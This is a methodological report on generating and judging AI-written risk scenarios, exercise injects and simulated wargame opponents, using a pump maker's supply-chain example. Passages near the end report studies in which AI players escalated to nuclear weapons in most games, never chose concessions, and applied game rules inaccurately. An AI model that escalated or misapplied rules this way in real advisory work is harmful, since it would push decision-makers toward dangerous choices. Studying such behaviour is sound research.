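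When Claude 4 Sonnet listed American states in this way, its probabilities closely followed how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. A "0.08" next to a canal closure may likewise reflect how often people write about closures, so the pump maker shouldn't treat these probabilities as forecasts or use them to calculate expected losses.

Showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a different one worked best in *NoveltyBench*. All three models tested, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, then roughly matched the variety of the eight people. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested a very similar technique and found that it did worse than verbalized sampling. They measured distance between embeddings, whereas *NoveltyBench* counted answers that would be useful in addition to each other, which seems closer to what a scenario set needs. After ten requests for something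 different, a model may start to propose impossible scenarios, so later drafts need the plausibility check at least as much as the first ones.

### Assigning drivers and mixing models

A planner can also specify the outcome of each scenario instead of letting the model choose. The pump maker's three yes-or-no drivers make eight combinations. If only late ships can stop the factory, one of these is impossible: a stoppage with the canal open and no diversion. A program can request one scenario for each of the other seven, such as "the canal is open, ships have diverted, the factory keeps running". If the drafts follow their instructions, they will cover all seven combinations, while twenty free drafts might miss most of them.

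The evidence on random choice supports this approach indirectly, because the model no longer has to choose at random, which it does badly. But mode collapse can continue inside each cell. All the scenarios with a closed canal may still begin with a grounded tanker, unless the planner adds the cause of the closure as another driver. The planner might also find what the grid leaves out by asking for a few drafts with no assigned cell and telling the model to avoid the listed drivers. To check that the model followed its assignments, a colleague who hasn't seen them can sort the drafts into cells.

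Mixing models looks better in the reanalysis than in the original study. Jiang and colleagues warned that using several models may not add real diversity, because their answers were so similar. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, the average Rao's entropy was 0.191 within a single model and 0.341 for all 15 together. This measure splits exactly into variety within and between models, so 44% of the total lay between them. Some of that surely reflects format, since some models wrote one metaphor and others wrote several. The river metaphor still appeared in 80.5% of the pooled answers. Trying two or three models from different developers takes little effort, but their agreement on a story shouldn't count as independent support for it.

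Developers can also try to reduce repetition during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep rare but good answers in the preference data, or reward novelty and surprise directly. Most companies that want scenarios can't retrain a leading model, so these methods matter to them mainly when choosing which model to use.

### Trying them on scenarios

Metaphors, jokes and short stories are an imperfect guide to scenario writing. Hypothetical scenarios were 22% of the requests that Jiang and colleagues collected, but the main figures combine them with all the other requests. A real scenario prompt also comes with documents about the company, which could make the drafts more alike by focusing them all on the same risk, or more varied by including risks that the model would have left out.

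The pump maker can test this with its own prompt by generating equal numbers of drafts with the plain request, verbalized sampling and the driver grid, using the same model and documents. Someone who doesn't know which method produced each draft would then remove the impossible ones and sort the rest by the response each would require.

Twenty drafts per method would be too few. If the plain request gave 14 calm scenarios out of 20 and verbalized sampling gave 10, chance could easily explain the difference. If they gave 70 and 50 out of 100, chance would be a poor explanation. Sorting 300 drafts takes a couple of days, which is a lot for one decision about motors but reasonable for a company that plans to use the same prompt every quarter.

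## Running a rating study with human judges

Embeddings and sorting can show that a model repeats itself, but people have to judge whether a scenario is believable and relevant to a company's decision. They usually score each scenario from 1 to 5. The design of the study can easily determine which set of scenarios scores higher.

### Score the set as well as the scenarios

Rating scenarios individually can't show whether a set is repetitive. If four judges each read a different version of the same story about a grounded tanker, all four versions may score 5 out of 5. Recruiting more judges won't help if each still reads only one scenario.

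In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked people and models why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. A model suggested a drifting sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of something like dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter. In one experiment, participants could take AI answers or write their own, and half took the AI's. Average quality, scored one answer at a time, was 24% higher than in a group working without AI, but the diversity of the whole collection was 16% lower.

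Product ideas show the same problem. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), people and AI produced the same number of ideas that scored above the median on both novelty and buyers' interest. But when the researchers placed 200 ideas from each group on a 35-square grid by meaning, the human ideas fell in 20 squares and the AI ideas in 16. Rewording all the ideas left 80% to 90% of the diversity gap, so writing style explains little of it.

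A rating study therefore needs a second task in which judges see whole sets. Nguyen and colleagues had people sort sets of answers into groups without knowing who had written them. The pump maker could ask its judges to group scenarios that call for the same response and write down any important risk that is missing. The judges should score the individual scenarios first, with each judge seeing them in a different random order, because the third scenario about a grounded tanker will seem less original than the first.

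The company also needs several AI sets and several human sets. If fifty judges compare only one of each, they will measure those two sets precisely, but the model's next set could be quite different.

### Who should judge

Someone who books container ships can say whether a vessel would wait ten days before sailing round Africa. Only the managers who set the reserve can say whether the scenario matters to them. Paid online participants are easy to recruit but probably can't answer either question.

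People also differ in how readily they call something implausible. For *Generation and annotation of item usage scenarios in e-commerce* (2025), three annotators judged each of 2,925 short AI-written scenarios about how shoppers use products. The strictest annotator rejected 21.5% of the scenarios and the most lenient 2.4%. At least one annotator rejected 17% of the scenarios, but two or more rejected only 3%. The pump maker's rule that a second reviewer must confirm each failure could therefore keep many scenarios that a single reviewer would reject.

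### Hide the source, then ask judges to guess it

Judges who know that a model wrote a scenario may score it lower or higher for that reason. Removing the author's name does not hide the source if one side writes in polished paragraphs and the other in notes. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite every idea in the same plain style, at about 100 words. Five judges then scored a mix of ideas from human teams and teams of AI agents for the same six problems, including a vulnerable supply chain. The AI ideas scored much higher on novelty (0.53 against 0.31) and about the same on usefulness (0.58 against 0.57).

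This is a good design to copy, although the human teams had at most 12 minutes per problem and about half their members were students. The judges also scored each idea separately, so the scores don't show whether the 4,541 AI ideas were as varied as the 341 human ones. Rewriting scenarios is also risky because a model may fix a contradiction that the judges were supposed to find, so someone should compare a few of the originals with the rewritten versions.

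At the end of the study, the judges should guess whether a person or an AI wrote each text. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers compared research proposals by AI agents with human papers. Nobody told them the source, but they labelled about 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, along with 39% of the human papers. When judges guess this well, their scores may partly reflect what they think of AI.

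### Ask one clear question at a time

A judge who gives a single score for "plausible and relevant" can't record that a scenario is plausible but irrelevant. It is better to ask two separate questions: "Which step, if any, could not happen?" and "Would this change how many motors you keep in reserve?"

Scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), workers scored 450 AI-written scenarios about the risks of using AI agents in their jobs. The averages were 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 2.96 for originality. To know whether 2.96 is low, we would need the same workers' scores for scenarios that people wrote. The pump maker's judges should therefore also score scenario sets that its own planners wrote under the same conditions as the model.

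### How many scores each scenario needs

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the scenarios and not from the judges. If one score has reliability *r*, the average of *k* scores has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The Spearman–Brown formula shows how quickly average ratings become more reliable as judges are added. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by AI models, uses it to decide how many ratings to collect. Its target reliability is 0.75, and the researchers collected 12 ratings per drawing to be safe.

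The table applies the formula to four kinds of material. The figure for drawings comes from an earlier collection that *PainterBench* cites. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examined forecasters' reasons for their predictions, probably the closest of the four materials to scenarios. Its figure is the average correlation between two raters, a rough substitute for reliability. The other two figures come from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which covers AI replies about mental health, and *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which covers how safe a street looks.

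| What people scored | One score | Average of 3 | Average of 10 | Scores needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of drawings | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 5 |
| Reasons for forecasts | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 7 |
| AI replies about mental health | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 9 |
| Safety of streets in photographs | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 19 |

If scenarios need as many scores as the reasons for forecasts do, the pump maker needs about seven for each scenario. Five sets of four scenarios from each side make 40 scenarios, or 280 scores. If each scenario takes five minutes to read, each of the seven judges would spend three hours and twenty minutes reading all 40, which is feasible.

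The formula assumes that judges disagree at random, but they often don't. The mental health experts disagreed because they worked from different clinical frameworks, and averaging their scores would have hidden that. A finance director who worries about the cost of stock might give a scenario 1 for relevance while the factory manager gives it 5. The average of 3 describes neither opinion, so the company should report the two groups' scores separately.

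A strict judge scores every scenario harshly, so giving her more scenarios to read doesn't remove the bias. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for such habits raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 in a dataset of toxic comments. Each judge should therefore score equal numbers of human-written and AI-generated scenarios, so that her strictness affects both equally.

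### How to read agreement figures

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be low even when judges nearly always agree. Suppose two judges pass or fail 100 scenarios and agree on 92. If each fails half the scenarios, chance would produce 50% agreement and kappa is 0.84. If each fails only five, chance would produce 90.5% agreement and kappa is 0.16.

In *TS-Skill* (2026), expert reviewers accepted or rejected questions written by three language models. The share of questions accepted by at least 80% of the reviewers was 87.9% for the weakest model and 97.1% for the strongest. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for the strongest model than for the weakest. A study of good scenarios should report the plain percentage of agreement as well as alpha.

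Low agreement can also mean that the scenarios are about equally good. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), raters agreed more when they compared systems that were very different. The pump maker can check whether its judges are careless by slipping in a few scenarios that should obviously fail, such as one in which a container ship sails from Asia to Germany in a day.

Merging points on a scale after raters have used it may not raise their agreement. When raters scored forecasters' reasons on a five-point scale, their average kappa was 0.24, and it fell to 0.20 when the researchers merged the five points into three. A company that wants pass-or-fail judgments should ask for them from the start.

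### The Futures Wheel study

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) reports a large rating study of AI-written foresight. The researchers used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method from the 1970s in which people start with a new development and repeatedly ask what would happen next. The four subjects were a chatbot companion, a talking toy, a hypothetical app for arranging assisted dying, and the griefbot, an avatar that imitates a dead relative. In one griefbot chain, families talk to the avatar every day, then sue each other over its misuse, and the courts become overloaded.

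For each product, six copies of GPT-4.1 mini brainstormed through three rounds without seeing each other's answers. In the first pilot, over 90% of the third-round outcomes were negative. The researchers therefore gave each copy a persona, which was only an attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. They ran the process 30 times per product, and few new risks appeared after about 20 runs. Runs produced an average of 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the product. The model then separated the risks from the benefits, and another model removed duplicates, leaving 27 to 47 risks.

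GPT-4.1 mini is an older model, and the researchers chose it partly because it was cheap. In their tests, GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences per run but cost roughly 75 times as much. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what today's best models could do.

Forty-two domain experts, such as teachers and psychologists, and 42 laypeople worked through the same kind of wheel individually. Of these 84 people, 48 had no help and 36 could ask an AI for suggestions. A separate group of 170 experts then scored the AI's risks, and another 120 scored the participants' risks. Seven "domain leaders", four of whom were doctoral candidates, scored both sets and discussed them in interviews.

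The raters first judged how likely and how severe each risk was, and whether it was *systemic*, meaning it could spread through markets or society. They then scored ten statements on specificity, novelty, usability and applicability. The table shows the main results for the three products where the paper compares AI with unaided people, with the AI's score first in each cell.

| What the experts judged | Toy | Griefbot | Assisted-dying app |
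|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic (share of "yes" answers) | 86% / 68% | 78% / 52% | 78% / 63% |
| Likelihood | 3.79 / 3.71 | 3.71 / 3.12 | 3.79 / 3.81 |
| Severity | 3.69 / 3.44 | 3.68 / 3.40 | 3.78 / 3.54 |
| Plausible | 3.81 / 4.06 | 3.86 / 3.57 | 3.73 / 4.04 |
| Specific to this product | 3.02 / 3.54 | 2.82 / 2.91 | 2.87 / 3.54 |
| New to the rater | 2.88 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.78 | 2.88 / 2.98 |
| Useful for policy | 3.73 / 3.85 | 4.03 / 3.16 | 3.96 / 3.80 |
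| Much to understand first | 3.60 / 2.54 | 3.63 / 2.75 | 3.65 / 2.95 |

The AI's risks were more often systemic than the human ones, but the experts found them harder to grasp. Neither set scored clearly higher on plausibility. The paper's list of questions seems to swap the wording for "plausible" and "connected to the product", but the AI's scores on the two were close. Novelty scores were about equal, which is hard to reconcile with the main text, where the human risks score only 1 to 2.3.

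The researchers measured diversity, the fifth part of the rubric, without raters. They had a model assign each risk to one of six categories, such as social or legal, and calculated an entropy score from the counts. This score misses repetition within a category. Four of the 21 AI risks that the paper lists for the chatbot companion mention overburdened healthcare systems. The step that removed duplicates covered only risks with exactly the same meaning, and experts scored each risk separately, so they had no reason to mark any of the four down.

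### Experts and leaders disagreed

Fröhling and colleagues report that the experts judged 93% of the AI-generated risks to be systemic, and the leaders about 75%. The 93% is presumably the share of risks that most experts called systemic, since the share of individual "yes" answers was lower. The screening may also have raised it, because the researchers showed each expert a sample risk before the study and kept only those who called it systemic. That excluded people who hadn't read the definition, but also some who would have applied it strictly. A second sample risk that was clearly not systemic would have caught people who say yes to everything.

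The leaders had more time to ask whether the product would cause the harm. One doubted that griefbots could make social cohesion collapse, and another objected that data breaches happen with any AI. But the seven leaders' individual figures ranged from 53% to 92%, so their average is only a rough guide.

The leaders also added 19 risks they thought were missing. For example, a child might report abuse only to the toy, so no adult would hear of it. Griefbots might take over arranging funerals, and a grey market in drugs might develop around the assisted-dying app. Only one of the 19, waste from mass-produced toys, was environmental.

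The AI's final list contained no environmental risks, and neither did the lists from the experts and laypeople. The AI's omission may be partly due to the instructions, which defined systemic effects in terms of markets, health, safety, rights and society but didn't mention the environment. Scoring each risk separately could not have revealed this gap, which is another reason to show judges the whole list.

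### Was the comparison fair?

People and AI used the same method under different conditions. For each product, the researchers could run the program 30 times, and a run typically took about two minutes and cost under ten cents. Each human group had six people per product, who worked through the wheel once. Speed and low cost are advantages of AI, but a longer list doesn't show that each attempt was better.

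The difference in prompting matters more. In the third round, the AI was told to give systemic consequences and was given a definition of the term, and the experts had a definition of systemic risk while scoring the results. The paper doesn't reproduce the instructions given to the human participants. If theirs were less explicit, part of the AI's lead on systemic risks came from the instructions. One expert wrote that people "become even more lonely than before", which might have counted as systemic if she had added "across society".

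The raters also weren't told whether a risk came from the AI or a human, but they could have guessed from its form. The AI's risks followed a fixed pattern of a consequence leading to a large impact, while some human risks were as short as "Tax increases". Different experts scored the AI and human risks, so some of the gap could come from one group being stricter. Fröhling and colleagues don't report inter-rater agreement for these scores either, which makes small differences hard to trust.

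The paper recommends using AI to produce a broad first list, and people to prune it and add to it. The study supports this fairly well, because the leaders found the lists a useful starting point but also found much to cut and add. It doesn't show that AI is better than people at finding systemic risks when both get the same instructions.

### Does it matter if AI scenarios pass as human?

In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, Kozachek (2023) tested whether experts could recognise AI scenarios. Kozachek condensed the scenarios in 238 reports, mostly from public institutions, into a set of 1,080 about Europe between 2030 and 2050, each typically one sentence long. The GPT models then wrote sets of the same size, and 42 experts in foresight, AI and language technology judged a random sample without knowing the source.

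Kozachek concluded that the experts could not tell the models' scenarios from human ones. But the experts labelled human scenarios "human-made" only about 35% of the time, compared with about 58% for GPT-3's scenarios and 55% for GPT-3.5's. If the texts had looked alike, these shares would have been about equal. The experts may have noticed a difference and misread it, perhaps because sentences cut down from long reports sounded mechanical. Even equal shares would not prove that the texts were alike. Showing that requires an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how small a difference counts as none.

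GPT-4's scenarios were less varied than the human ones, with 2,261 different words compared with 4,002. Kozachek calls GPT-4's vocabulary the least varied of all, although one of the two GPT-3 versions used only 1,820 different words and left 418 of its scenarios unfinished. Asked about ecology, GPT-4 wrote that renewable hydrogen would be a "mainstream" energy carrier by 2030, a "vital" one by 2040 and an "integral part" of the energy landscape by 2050. Any of these sentences could pass as human-written, but a reader who saw all three would recognise the same scenario with different dates.

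A text that passes as human has no obvious signs of AI authorship, which helps when a study has to be blind or a message in an exercise has to look real. The scenario may still be implausible or irrelevant, and people write plenty of weak scenarios too, as the pandemic collection showed. A single sentence also leaves little room for errors in a chain of events. The result may not hold for longer texts and newer models, since reviewers in *IdeaTaste* often recognised AI proposals.

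A scenario can also be useful without passing as human-written. The purchasing manager may be able to tell at once that a model wrote "Wait, then divert", but if the scenario leads her to notice that the reserve is 2,000 motors short, it has still helped the company.

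## Judging injects and simulated opponents in exercises

Judges can rate a scenario by reading it, but an inject has to work on players mid-game. Organisers also use language models to play opponents, and they can't read those opponents' moves in advance.

### What an inject has to do

Suppose the pump maker runs a morning exercise to find out whether its purchasing manager can keep the factory going when the contingency plan runs into trouble. In the exercise, a grounded ship has blocked the canal for three days, so the company has just ordered 5,000 motors by air, as the plan requires. The next delivery will be 22 days late, and the warehouse holds 20,000 motors. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* calls these fixed details the "ground truth", and every inject has to agree with them.

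An inject also has to fit what the players have done so far. In *Five Guidelines for Creating Effective Disaster Exercise Injects*, Riecker (2016) advises dropping an inject if the players have already done what it was meant to prompt. He also warns against messages from a sender who would never send them, and says that no message should come from a player.

The guide to INJECT, a platform for running exercises, links each inject to a player activity the organisers can observe, such as comparing, deciding or negotiating, and that activity to a learning objective. Designers can start from the objective or from the story. A language model asked for "ten realistic injects" will probably start from the story because the request doesn't mention an objective, so the prompt should state one.

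The players should also face a choice with at least two defensible answers. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), a review of discussion-based exercises, cites the criticism that these exercises rarely contain uncertain, complex problems without an obvious solution. But players learn little from a problem they cannot solve in the time available. Riecker suggests keeping spare injects to speed the exercise up or slow it down.

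Here are two injects for 10:15. In the first, the air freight company writes to the purchasing manager: "We can fly only 2,500 of your motors this week. The other 2,500 will cost double. Please confirm by 10:45." In the second, all players see a news report: "Suez crisis deepens. German pump factories stand still without motors, and experts fear months of disruption."

| Question | 0 points | 2 points | Freight | News |
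|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it fit the state of play? | It contradicts the ground truth or earlier events | It agrees with both | 2 | 0 |
| Is the sender right? | This sender would never send it | It is a normal message from this sender | 2 | 2 |
| Does it force a choice? | No decision, or one obvious answer | Several defensible answers and a deadline | 2 | 0 |
| Does it serve the aim? | The response shows nothing relevant | The response shows whether the players can do the task | 2 | 0 |
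| Is the difficulty workable? | Trivial, or impossible in the time | A test player manages it with some effort | 1 | 0 |

The 2,500 motors would cover the expected shortage of 2,000, with half a day's supply to spare. Paying double for the rest would add another two and a half days' supply, so a careful manager could defend either answer. The inject gets only one point for difficulty until somebody has tried it, because half an hour may be too short to work out the shortage and check the budget.

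The news report sounds more dramatic, but it contains an error, because the players' own factory is a German pump factory and it is running. Correcting the error wouldn't make the inject usable, since nobody has to do anything in response. An inject that scores zero in any row should be rewritten, however high its total. The total is only for choosing among injects with no zeros.

### Injects written during the game

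A program can also write injects while the game is running. The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, have tested one called Snow Globe, which lets players do whatever they like and generates new events in response. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people worked on a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants. Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had helped.

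Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so presumably only four people answered. They also rated the whole experience, so we learn little about the injects from their answers. Brennan and colleagues argue that a model's tendency to make things up is an advantage in a wargame, because the game needs unplanned events. But the ground truth has to stay fixed, because if a model invents a second warehouse at 11:00, the purchasing manager's calculations are worthless.

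A September 2025 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes how teachers kept control of the facts in a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They discussed the main results of each turn, and a model expanded these into intelligence reports with timelines and estimated losses. The teachers corrected invented details and sometimes changed an outcome so that students had to deal with a particular problem, such as recovering a disabled ship. They found that the work went faster each turn, but they still reviewed every report.

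### Ratings from a cyber defence exercise

The largest of these tests took place at CIDeX 2025, a three-day exercise in Singapore in which teams defended computer networks. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, compared attack scenarios written by human experts with scenarios from an AI system they had built. All six teams faced the same two human-written scenarios. Three of the teams also faced one AI-generated scenario, and the other three faced a different one.

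The day after the exercise, players filled in a 12-item questionnaire without knowing which scenario came from the AI. They rated each scenario from 1 to 7 on four scales: how much they felt they had learned, and how engaging, believable and challenging it was. Of the 129 players who had faced an AI scenario, 84 replied, and Tung and colleagues analysed the 75 who had attended throughout and given valid identification. These players gave 225 ratings on each scale, 150 of human scenarios and 75 of AI ones.

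| Scale | Human average | AI average | Difference | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 5.51 | 5.48 | −0.027 | −0.27 to 0.22 |
| Engagement | 5.40 | 5.44 | +0.040 | −0.19 to 0.27 |
| Believability | 5.69 | 5.66 | −0.031 | −0.26 to 0.20 |
| Challenge | 5.51 | 5.50 | −0.015 | −0.24 to 0.21 |

An ordinary significance test can't show that two things are alike. A small study might find AI scenarios 0.1 points worse, with a confidence interval from −0.9 to +0.7. That difference is not significant, but the AI scenarios could still be 0.9 points worse.

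An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the two differ by at least some amount that matters, and checks whether the data rule this out. Tung and colleagues set the amount at 0.50 standard deviations, which here is about half a point. They tested separately whether the AI scenarios could be worse or better by that much. The scenarios count as equivalent if the data rule out both possibilities at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −0.50 and +0.50, because the interval leaves out 5% at each end.

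All four scales passed with a bound of half a standard deviation. That bound is common but generous, since a difference of 0.4 would count as no difference. The intervals are narrow enough that all four scales would also have passed with a bound of 0.30, but only the challenge scale would have passed with 0.25.

### What the ratings missed

The scenarios differed much more than their ratings did. In the human-written attacks, the intruders took over 11 and 28 computers, compared with three and four in the AI ones. The human scenarios covered all seven stages of a standard attack model and used 16 and 10 techniques, while the AI scenarios covered six stages and used six and eight techniques. But in both AI scenarios, the intruders moved through more computers in sequence than in one of the human scenarios.

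Tung and colleagues suggest that simpler scenarios may be enough for training, since players noticed no added benefit from the extra techniques. They may be right, but players may not notice what a simpler scenario leaves out. A team that has only ever cleaned up four computers, for example, hasn't practised deciding which of 28 to save first.

It is also unclear how well the questionnaire could detect a difference. Each person tended to rate all three scenarios similarly, and 76% to 83% of the variation in ratings came from differences between people. The four scales were so closely correlated (0.83 to 0.90) that they mostly measured one general impression. Average ratings were already high, and on 11 of the 12 items more than 15% of answers were at the maximum, which left little room for a better scenario to score higher. Including a deliberately weak scenario would have shown whether people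 rated bad scenarios lower than good ones.

The equivalence test would have failed only if the 54 players missing from the analysis had rated the AI scenario about 0.7 points below the human ones on average. That seems unlikely, because the other 75 saw almost no difference.

Selection matters more because the researchers generated several AI scenarios and picked which ones to use. The result therefore applies to AI drafts that experts have chosen, not to the system's first output.

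Observers could fill some of these gaps by recording what players do. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* describes a tool that observers use to score players on timeliness, accuracy, relevance, completeness and cost-effectiveness. These scores wouldn't show whether a scenario felt real, so an exercise needs both kinds of evidence.

### An AI plays Russia

A simulated opponent has to respond sensibly for a whole game, and nobody can check its moves against a ground truth. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had an AI play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* what the players and four outside specialists on Russia thought of the AI's play. The AI was an older model, which Wolfe calls "ChatGPT 4.0".

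The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The allies then split between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument. The judges found the AI's behaviour coherent from turn to turn and recognised its tendency to use deniable pressure.

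They also found it too rational and predictable. It raised the pressure step by step, almost regardless of what NATO did, and never made a nuclear threat or a wildly disproportionate move. Wolfe blames this partly on the instructions, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not Putin's personality, and partly on language models' tendency to give consensus answers.

The AI made factual mistakes too. It based a "safety zone" on a maritime treaty that doesn't provide for one, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, and it offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. A game organiser had checked each move for obvious errors before the players saw it.

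This was one game, and Wolfe gives the judges' comments but no scores. No human team played Russia for comparison. Officials in a seminar room might have been just as methodical, in which case the judges found a weakness of wargames rather than of AI. Wolfe acknowledges that the accuracy of such an opponent is hard to validate.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre found a different weakness that same month, when it tried AI in the wargame Frontlines of Rasputitsa. *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that a game played entirely by AI told a coherent story but had "critical procedural failures". In a second round with human players, the AI explained the rules well but applied them inaccurately. It did much better in a third round, after the designers rewrote the rules in a structured format, but the centre gives no error counts to show the size of the improvement. Illegal moves are easy to miss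 in a good story, so a judge should check whether the AI followed the rules separately from judging the story.

### Simulated players and human experts

An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), gave the same US–China crisis to 107 national security experts in 21 teams and to teams simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 13, and GPT-4 showed none for eight. With only 21 human teams, however, the study could have missed sizeable differences.

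The simulated players' discussions were much less humanlike than their choices. The players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what the teams did.

Those models are now old, and later ones seem to follow a persona better. In Snow Globe's first trial, which used a small model, the personalised assistants behaved much alike. In the April 2025 game, which used the larger GPT-4o, they differed in the expected ways. Anyone using simulated players can repeat the pacifist test in an afternoon. If the pacifists and the sociopaths make the same moves, the personas are not affecting play.

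### Where the escalation comes from

Wolfe's AI was too restrained, but other AI players have been aggressive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 nuclear crises against each other. Claude Sonnet 4 used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models could also have chosen any of eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but they never did.

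The results depended heavily on the type of game. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the study can't fully separate the two effects.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI players escalate because of the game's objectives. In their border crisis, AI players who set their own goals avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, it turned to nuclear weapons. They don't claim to have settled the question, because they ran each version only a few times and their players wrote moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu. Other researchers blame the training text, which contains far more about deterrence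 and coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson propose testing the same model in the same scenario, with and without a menu and with and without an assigned goal.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models single questions instead of having them play whole games. In 76 escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%. Models used nuclear weapons far more often in Payne's games, which suggests that the format matters, although the models and crises also differed.

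The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies.

Their most useful finding for exercise organisers is that the answers were unstable. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. A single game is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually plays. Repeating the game helps with this instability but doesn't correct a bias that appears every time. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, for example, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation on the board.

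A fixed list of options can hide the answer a model would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. An organiser who offers only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" would miss these conditional offers.

### When an AI opponent is worth using

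Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney of RAND, a US research institute, argue in Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* that AI is reasonably sound for familiar questions, where the organisers can check the results by other means. The risk grows when the subject is poorly understood, and grows further when the organisers also have to build a completely new game to study it. They also warn against using AI in place of human judgement, for example to impersonate an adversary. Players may then learn how people react to a machine and believe that they have learned about the enemy, which Worman and Rooney call "a dangerous mirage of knowledge".

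They wrote this in April 2025 and had a low opinion of the models of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, but the main argument doesn't depend on model quality. A better model will confuse treaties less often, but there is still no record of what Russia would have done about an imaginary drilling platform. A more convincing opponent might make the mirage worse.

However, AI players are cheap, and organisers can change one instruction and run the game again, which is nearly impossible with 15 attachés. Human experts playing Russia are also only guessing at what it would do. League and Dawson add that human players are idiosyncratic too, and that AI players should only have to match them.

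The Arctic game shows how a simulated opponent can be useful without being accurate. The allies disagreed about how to answer staged footage, and they would need to settle that even if Russia never drills near Svalbard. But the game gave planners no good reason to expect Russia to be as restrained as the simulated opponent.

In the pump maker's game, an AI could play the air freight company and negotiate the price of carrying the second 2,500 motors. The purchasing manager could compare the AI's offers with real quotes from previous years. The pump maker has no such record for a government deciding whether to close the canal. If an AI played the government, the game could show how managers cope with a closure, but not how likely one is.

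## Using AI models as judges

Seven people can each read 40 scenarios in an afternoon, but few companies could get them each to read 300. An *AI judge*, a language model that scores or ranks outputs, can read 300 in minutes. But it makes systematic errors, so a company needs to find out which questions it answers well before trusting its scores.

### Setting up the judge

The prompt gives the judge the facts of the case, such as the reserve of 20,000 motors, and a *rubric*, which lists the questions and explains what each score means. The judge then either scores each scenario separately or picks the better of two. Separate scores work well for pass-or-fail checks, but pairwise choices are better for comparing scenarios, because the judge has to pick a winner even if it would give nearly everything a 4. But 20 scenarios make 190 pairs, and the judge should see each pair twice, with the order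 swapped.

A judge may favour whichever text comes first, so each pair is judged in both orders. Suppose the judge gives "Long way round" an 80% chance of being the better scenario when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Averaging the two to get 65% cancels a fixed preference for one position, and the 30-point gap shows how strong that preference is. If the judge only names a winner and the winner changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.

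A model can also score the same text differently on another run, so averaging its scores over several runs helps. A *panel* combines scores from several models, preferably from different developers.

### Which questions to give it

If the judge reports a contradiction, it can quote the two conflicting statements, and a reviewer can check them in seconds. Quotes from the scenario aren't enough to check its answer to "Does this challenge what management takes for granted?", because the answer depends on what these particular managers believe.

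| Question | What the AI judge does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Do two statements conflict? | Quotes both | A reviewer, for every failure |
| Is the arithmetic right? | Extracts the delay and the stock level | A program |
| Which scenarios call for the same response? | Sorts them into groups fixed in advance | The judge, if it passes a test |
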